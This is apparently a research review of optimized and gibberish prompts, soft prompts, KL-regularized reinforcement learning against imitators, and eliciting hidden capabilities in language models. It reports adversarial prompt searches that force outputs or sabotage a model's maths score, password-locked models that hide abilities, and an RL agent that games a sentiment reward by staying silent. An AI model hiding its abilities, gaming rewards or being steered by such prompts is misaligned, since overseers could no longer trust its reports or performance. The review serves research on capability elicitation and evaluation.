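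*Evil twins are not that evil* found traces of ordinary language in gibberish prompts optimized from random tokens. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens within these prompts never occur in the training data of the Pythia model tested, but the pairs where the prompt meets the output are about as common as in natural text. The search seems to end the prompt with a word that leads naturally into the target output, and the tokens that matter earlier in the prompt are often loosely related to the target's subject. Removing or replacing tokens had similar effects on optimized and ordinary prompts, which suggests that the model handles both similarly.

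A more recent study, *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), fine-tuned models on a small set of high-quality instructions and answers, with each instruction replaced by a garbled equivalent found by search. In a standard comparison of answers, these models won 49.8% (Llama-3-8B), 47.1% (Gemma-2-9B) and 52.2% (Llama-3-70B) of the time against models trained on the original instructions, where 50% would be an even match. However, both groups trained on the same answers and may have learned mostly from those.

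If gibberish prompts work like ordinary ones, their outputs should be ordinary too. The first two of these studies can't test this, because they searched only for prompts that produce ordinary text. One looked for prompts that reproduce the model's replies to a normal request, and the other for prompts that reproduce its continuations of Wikipedia sentences. They show that gibberish can produce human-like text, but not what else it can produce.

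### Evidence that models process gibberish differently

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) looked inside two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, while they answered factual questions such as which continent a place belongs to. It compared prompts written by people with text prompts and soft prompts found by a search, each about five tokens long. The larger model answered correctly 28.8% of the time with the human prompts, 46.1% with the searched text prompts and 58% with the soft prompts.

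The searched text prompts were almost random by the model's estimate, with an average perplexity of about 30,000, against 400 for the human prompts. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in this vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,265. Different kinds of prompt also activated different parts of the network. On a scale from 0 to 100, the activated units overlapped by 33 to 66 for two prompts of the same kind, but by only 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's kind from the activations at any layer. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have by chance developed a separate pathway for unnatural input.

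If so, what a model learned about continuing human text may not apply to gibberish, and gibberish prompts could produce any output. In this experiment, the outputs were correct answers to simple questions, which the search had selected for. Both models are also small and date from 2022. The overlap between human and searched prompts was higher on the larger model, so the separate pathway may fade as models get larger, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

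The two lines of evidence are compatible. A garbled prompt that contains "stars" can give a model the topic through the model's normal language processing, while a string with no such words may have to work some other way. Neither line of evidence is a reason to think the bound holds for every prompt.

### An imitator that asks for help

Some imitators do come with a bound of the required kind. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one that learns from a human demonstrator while it works and hands the decision back when it is unsure. It keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how well it has predicted the demonstrator so far. At each step, it consults only the candidates with substantial weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and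 with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two candidates remain:

| Next word | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| coffee | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| water | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (ask the demonstrator) | | | 0.2 |

If either candidate correctly describes the demonstrator, the imitator itself never writes a word with higher probability than the demonstrator would, which is the human bound with C = 1. The bound holds after every prompt, including one found by a search for awkward prompts, because the theory makes no assumption about where the input comes from. After a gibberish prompt, the candidates would probably disagree and the imitator would ask the demonstrator. When the words the demonstrator then chooses are counted too, each word's total probability stays below twice the human one. Over a long text, that factor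 can compound.

The guarantee holds only if the true demonstrator is among the candidates and stays among those the imitator consults. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true demonstrator's starting weight and α (unrelated to the mixture weight above) is the cut-off for consulting a candidate. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, the probability is at least 99%. Nobody knows w for a real person, so nobody knows how small α has to be. Cohen and colleagues accept that in many settings no candidate will match the person exactly. For the text of the whole internet, an exact match seems impossible.

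They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. The sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities, over an infinite run, has an expected value of at most

(number of actions) × α^−3 × (24/w + 12)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the values of w and α just given, this comes to about 10^36. The sum is finite, as claimed, but the theorem would allow the imitator to ask about every token anyone has ever written. Their theorem that unlikely events stay unlikely has the same weakness. It gives a useful limit with these numbers only for events with a human probability below about e^(−10^12).

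In practice, the imitator may ask far less than the theorem allows. In a small simulation, it learned to pick restaurant features for three travel agency clients, who would quit if the recommendations didn't match their tastes. It had about half a million candidate models, which included the true one by design. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked about 490 times per run on average, and no client quit. For a language model, the candidates would have to cover everything people write, and nobody has built such an imitator at that scale.

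### Close to the imitator, far from people

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what can go wrong when reinforcement learning optimizes against an ordinary imitator, one that doesn't ask for help. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs score well on a reward. Developers commonly limit this process by penalizing KL divergence from the original imitator, expecting that a model that stays close to an imitator of people will stay close to people.

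That inference fails because KL divergences don't add up the way distances do. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The imitator's divergence from people, as training measures it, is the same 0.0145 bits as before. A new model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But the new model's divergence from people, measured in the opposite direction from training, is infinite because the new model sometimes takes an action that people never take.

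Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of its demonstrators and gives shorter programs more weight. For any such model, there is a second one that behaves identically until an unprecedented event, then pursues a simple goal. If describing the event and the goal takes Δ extra bits of program, the second model starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. The training data can't lower this ratio, because the two models have made identical predictions so far. After the event, the imitator must therefore give the simple goal roughly a 2^−Δ share of its probability, even if no person would ever behave that way. An optimizer can then switch to pursuing the goal, which adds about Δ bits of divergence from the imitator no matter how long the optimizer continues.

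The formula doesn't include the amount of training data. More data makes the simplest event that has never happened more complicated to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

The theorem describes a policy that changes the model's choices, whereas an optimized prompt leaves the model unchanged but can have a similar effect. If Δ is 40, the simple behaviour has a share of about one in a trillion, and a prompt can raise that share by supplying 40 bits of evidence, as with the whaling logs. Twenty tokens can carry about 300 bits. A gibberish prompt is also likely to count as an event that has never happened before. Whether some prompt does this on a real model has to be tested by experiment, because the idealized imitator can't be computed.

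Cohen and colleagues ran a related experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and a sentiment program rewarded the agent whenever the student's reply sounded positive. The agent could depart from Mixtral's own predictions by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. It learned to say nothing, which usually got an empty reply that the program scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. With the larger budget, the agent used most of it in the first few turns. It could then stay silent with almost no further departure from Mixtral's predictions, because Mixtral, given the silence so far, predicted more of it.

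A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations features a teacher who answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from people. They did not measure how often real teachers do this. With the same total budget, the silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations, so a small divergence per token doesn't mean that behaviour stays normal. Mixtral's own teacher was favoured over the agent with the larger budget in 89% of GPT-3.5's transcript comparisons.

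The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an optimizer can draw out a pattern that sampling would seldom produce, and that the imitator then helps to keep the pattern going. But a teacher staying quiet is not very alien behaviour. And although silence is simple, its simplicity doesn't come from earning a high reward, as it does in the theorem.

As a remedy, they propose measuring divergence from the imitator that asks for help. If the assumptions hold, that imitator's probabilities never exceed the true demonstrator's, so any model within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. They could not test this because they know of no practical way to train such an imitator on language.

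### Which experiments test the claim?

An experiment can test whether training on human text limits what optimized prompts can bring out only if its target is something people would not write after the same input. Most work on optimized prompts does not meet this condition, because its targets are texts such as encyclopedia sentences, news titles and passages from novels. A model that produces these is still producing the kind of text people write, though it may not be a sensible reply to the prompt.

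Random strings are the clearest case. After a prompt that tells a reader nothing about it, a string of 100 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a human probability of about 2^−1,560. A model that writes this string with a probability near 1 would need a C of about 2^1,560. A soft prompt of one vector can make a model produce hundreds of tokens of random words, which refutes any theory that human imitation limits what the model's weights can produce. A defender of such a theory can reply that it covers only prompts a person could read, and that a vector isn't text.

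There is less evidence for text prompts. Cherepanova and Zou searched for gibberish prompts that would force a model to output random strings, and succeeded for fewer than 3% of the strings. A prompt that asks the model to copy the string works for many more, but people also copy when asked, so this doesn't go beyond a human limit. The best evidence against such a limit for text comes from forcing single tokens. On Falcon-7b, short prompts placed before a Wikipedia passage made nearly half of a set of random tokens the most likely continuation. Most people would presumably ignore the stray tokens at the start and finish the sentence sensibly.

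Even this is not a measured violation, because the experiment recorded which token ranked first but not its probability. It also had no human baseline. Researchers could get one by showing the same gibberish and the same passage to, say, 1,000 people and asking them to write the next word. If none of them wrote the target, its human probability would be below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A model that gave the target a probability of 0.9 would then be giving it at least 300 times the human probability.

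No one seems to have made this comparison, on older models or on those from 2025 and 2026. The 2025 study of garbled instructions compares the quality of answers, and answers can be equally good however far they are from what people would have written. The result would also depend on what participants are told. Someone asked to guess how the text continues might write "although" after a prompt that repeats the word four times, but someone asked to complete the sentence would not.

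## Does forcing a text show that the model has the ability behind it?

A soft prompt that makes a model write random words takes it outside the human range, but writing random words isn't a skill. If an optimized prompt makes a model write out a correct proof, whether this shows that the model can prove the theorem depends on what the person running the search knew. Someone who already has the proof can look for a prompt that reproduces it word for word, while someone who doesn't have it can only score the model's attempts and look for a prompt that raises the score.

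### Searching with the answer in hand

A 40-token proof at 3 bits per token carries about 120 bits, and a ten-token prompt can carry about 156. Because the searcher uses the proof to choose the prompt, the prompt can encode the whole proof in a form that the model happens to decode.

The same searcher could put an error in the third line and look for a prompt that forces the false proof. If both versions have about the same surprisal, the search should succeed about equally often, so forcing either one doesn't show that the model can tell a valid step from an invalid one. Soft prompts can supply even more information. A single vector for Llama-3.1-8B supplied nearly 4,900 bits, enough for about 1,600 tokens of either version.

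If a true proof is easier to force than false ones of the same length and style, that would be some evidence that the model assigns higher probability to correct steps, but comparing the surprisal of the true and false versions can test this without searching for prompts. If a ten-token prompt forces a 400-token proof, the model almost certainly supplied most of the proof. But if the proof appeared in the training text, the model probably memorized it rather than working out the steps.

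Another check is to change the question. If the prompt forces the same proof after a different theorem, the text came from the prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves that, for any given transformer, a prompt that is long enough compared with the answer it forces will force that answer almost as well after any other question of the same length that ends in the same token. The result doesn't specify how long is enough for a real model.

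### Searching with only a score

A searcher who doesn't know the answers can still supply them by accident, by choosing prompts that happen to score well. Suppose a model knows nothing about the subject of a ten-question true-or-false test, and each gibberish prompt produces random answers. Each prompt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten questions right, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 49 of the one-token prompts will do so. On ten new questions, the same 49 prompts would average five correct answers.

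The number of attempts limits how likely a search is to succeed by luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is at most N·p. A model that solves a problem once in a billion tries has at most a 2-in-a-million chance of solving it within 2,000. If a search of 2,000 attempts solves it anyway, it has probably found prompts that make the solution more likely. To measure how much the prompts helped, one can run the model the same number of times with an ordinary prompt.

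Some checkers supply much more than a score. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes a search in which a language model reads failed attempts and written feedback, then rewrites the prompt. In one application, GPT-4o wrote programs for an AMD chip, and the feedback on an error could include passages from the technical manual. The programs' average use of the chip's parallel hardware rose from 4.25% to 30.52%. This improvement doesn't show that GPT-4o already knew how to program the chip, because the manual supplied part of the knowledge and the search practised on the same tasks that counted towards the score.

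Fresh problems separate a skill from a lucky fit. How many practice problems would make them unnecessary? A standard argument uses only the number of prompts. For the practice score of every k-token prompt to lie within ε of its true score, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N = [k·ln V + ln(2/δ)] / (2ε²)

practice problems. With ten-token prompts, a vocabulary of 50,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 5,600. The bound in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* has the same form but larger constants, and requires about 94,000. The paper also constructs a model for which too few problems are disastrous. With the same vocabulary, a ten-token prompt can solve 25 practice problems and at most a tenth of all problems of that kind. Testing on problems that the search never saw is much cheaper, since 100 of them are enough to estimate a score to within about ten points.

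### When fresh problems are not enough

A prompt can score well even on new problems because it has been fitted to a pattern in the practice problems. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found this with BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They optimized a prompt for each type of fact, such as where a person was born, using up to 1,000 examples, and tested it on other facts of the same type. They also repeated the search on a copy of the network with random weights, which contains no factual knowledge.

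| Method | BERT | Same network, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | 30.6% | not tested |
| Optimized text prompts | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| Soft prompts | 50.8% | 19.9% |
| Training the weights | 51.9% | 19.8% |

The soft prompts got a fifth of the facts right on the random network, mostly by making it give the most common answer every time. For example, Antarctica was the answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on. Zhong and colleagues therefore separated out the facts that a model could predict from the examples alone. On BERT, soft prompts beat handwritten ones by 34 points on these easy facts (75.6% against 41.5%) but by only 9 points on the rest (33.0% against 24.3%).

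Text prompts can do more than draw out knowledge, despite the 0% on the random network. On the trained BERT, the search found a string containing "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated" that made the model answer "bishop" for every person when asked what position they held. A random network is harder to steer with words, so this control can understate what the search contributes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained a prefix on a random GPT-2, which also did barely better than always giving the most common label.

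In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left all the middle layers random and trained only the input vectors and the output layer. These models added ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy on new examples. A random network of the same design memorized only 4.5% of a set of arbitrary pairs, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained one. A high score on a random network therefore shows that the ability needn't come from training on text, but not necessarily that the input contained the answers.

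### Conditional distance

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, suggests measuring how accessible a behaviour is by the number of soft-prompt vectors it takes to produce it. Let L(n) be a model's average loss on a task with an optimized prompt of n vectors, and let T be a loss that counts as success. The conditional distance is

C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

Many tasks have no natural threshold, so Nordby mainly uses the point of saturation, which is the smallest n at which another vector lowers the loss by no more than a small amount ε. (The printed formula subtracts the losses in the wrong order, so that any improvement would count as saturation, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

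Nordby tested small Pythia models on several tasks and measured the losses on data that the search hadn't used. This table shows some of the results:

| Task | Model | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary text | Pythia-410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeat one token | Pythia-410M | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token phrase | Pythia-410M | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
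| Predict the token eight places ahead | Pythia-410M | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path through a grid | Pythia-410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | Pythia-160M | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Undo chat training | TinyLlama chat | 2.334 | 2.354 | 2.307 | 2.296 | 2.294 |

Repeating one token is very accessible, because four vectors bring the loss almost to zero. Predicting ordinary text doesn't improve at all, as expected, since the model was already trained to do that.

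Token skipping shows why the point of saturation is hard to interpret on its own. The loss hardly falls after the first vector but stays above 7, and Nordby suspects that the prompt only pushes the model towards common words. Early saturation can mean either that a skill is easy to reach or that the model doesn't have it, and only the remaining loss distinguishes the two.

For the last row, Nordby compared TinyLlama's chat version with the original model on ordinary web text. Without a prompt, the chat version's loss was 0.025 higher. With a prompt of 64 optimized vectors on each model, the gap fell to 0.009. The prompt had undone part of the chat training, but the chat version was still much more likely than the original to write dialogue.

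The distances depend on how well the search works. Nordby could not find a single vector that made Pythia-410M repeat a nine-token phrase, yet Kuratov and colleagues stored 72 tokens of random words in one vector for the same model. Their search ran for up to 5,000 steps, while Nordby's ran for 512 and had to find a prompt that worked in the middle of any text. Nordby acknowledges that most of the searches stopped before converging.

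A long soft prompt may also learn the task instead of drawing out a skill the model already has. In chess, the loss on Pythia-160M kept falling up to 1,024 vectors, where it reached 0.91, but the model still struggled to produce valid moves. The search had used 28 million tokens of chess games. A separate small network produced each vector from the players' ratings, and the 1,024 networks together have about 100 million trainable parameters, compared with 160 million in the model itself. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the prompt learning chess notation from the games. Running the same searches on a Pythia model with random weights would help separate what the prompt learned from what the model already knew.

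### Prompts compared with changes to the weights

A method for revealing hidden abilities can be tested on a model already known to have them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the input contains a password. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights on examples, often fully recovered an ability from a few good demonstrations without the password. It could also recover other abilities, including ones locked with different passwords. Demonstrations of one ability are unlikely to teach another, so the fine-tuning probably revealed abilities the model already had. Greenblatt and Roger warn that fine-tuning may fail when nobody can provide good demonstrations, for instance because the model is better at the task than people are.

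Prompts have limits that weight changes don't share. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to predict coin flips, with a different randomly biased coin for each sequence. A six-vector soft prompt then made it predict a coin with a bias of 0.2 as well as possible, which none of the 64 possible six-token text prompts did. But when each sequence came from one of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, adjusting the weights reached the best possible score and even a 25-vector soft prompt did not.

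Their explanation is that the model learned to estimate a single bias from the flips it has seen. A prompt acts like extra flips, which narrow the estimate around one value. A run of mostly tails suggests a low bias and an even mixture suggests 0.5, but no run of flips can rule out everything except 0.2 and 0.8. This argument doesn't apply to soft prompts, since their vectors don't correspond to any flips, but they also failed in the experiment.

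On practical tasks, a prompt can do better than fine-tuning. Agrawal and colleagues compared their prompt search with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B, scoring both on held-out problems from six benchmarks. The prompts did better on five and averaged 54.9, against 48.9 for reinforcement learning and 45.2 for the original model. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, 38% to 32%. It used only a score, while the prompt search also used written feedback, so the result shows which method made better use of its budget, not which could eventually bring out more of the model's ability. The same prompts raised the average of a different model, GPT-4.1 Mini, by 9 points, so they must contain generally useful instructions and not only tricks that suit Qwen's weights.

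An optimized prompt can also keep a model from showing a skill it has. When Agrawal and colleagues searched for prompts that lower a model's score, they found one that mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into the instructions. With it, GPT-5 Mini solved 10% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition instead of 76%. In most cases the model ended with the placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer.

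A third way to look for hidden skills is to alter a model's activations. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained to reason through problems step by step. They looked for vectors that make a base model perform a particular kind of reasoning step, and used the reasoning model to choose which vector to add and when. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, adding these vectors closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and the reasoning model. In the largest pair, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. For four models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, the method closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills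 it already has.

They argue that the vectors carry too little information to supply the answers, because they are added at only 5% to 12% of the tokens. The arithmetic doesn't quite support this, since choosing among 15 vectors at 50 tokens of a 500-token solution gives about 195 bits, far more than a numerical answer needs. The controls are more convincing. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse, and choosing the type of reasoning step at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. But the reasoning model still ran alongside the base model on every test problem, so the base model didn't decide by itself when to use its skills. By contrast, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that vectors that made a reasoning model go back and reconsider its steps had no such effect on its base model, even when the researchers had computed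 them from the base model's own activations.

### A human limit on ability

The human limit discussed earlier was a bound on how much more often a model can write a text than people would. The term could also mean that a model trained only on human text can't solve problems that no person can solve. Evidence against the first limit, such as a vector that forces random words, has little bearing on the second, because the searcher chose every word.

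A model could also exceed human ability without breaking the bound on probabilities. Suppose a web page contains the line "62,615,533 = 7,907 × 7,919". Its writer probably started with the two primes and multiplied them, which takes a minute. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it has to find the factors to predict the rest, which is much harder. A perfect imitator would write the factors as often as they appear in human text, and would therefore factor numbers faster than nearly all the people it imitates. Whether real training can take a model past human ability is an empirical question, since no real model is a perfect imitator.

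A test of the limit must use problems whose answers the prompt search doesn't have. An experimenter could take a base model trained only to predict text, optimize a prompt on solved problems, and then test that prompt on unsolved ones, using a program to check the proofs. Comparing the results with the same number of attempts using an ordinary prompt would show how much the search helped. The experiments in this section used problems with known answers, so even their best results don't exceed what people can do.

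Leading models of 2026 have proved theorems that no person had proved, but their training includes reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so these proofs don't test the claim about pure imitators. If Venhoff and colleagues' finding also held for these models, much of their skill would already be in the base model, and a good enough input might bring it out. But that finding comes from models with at most 32 billion weights solving school and competition mathematics, and may not extend to research problems.
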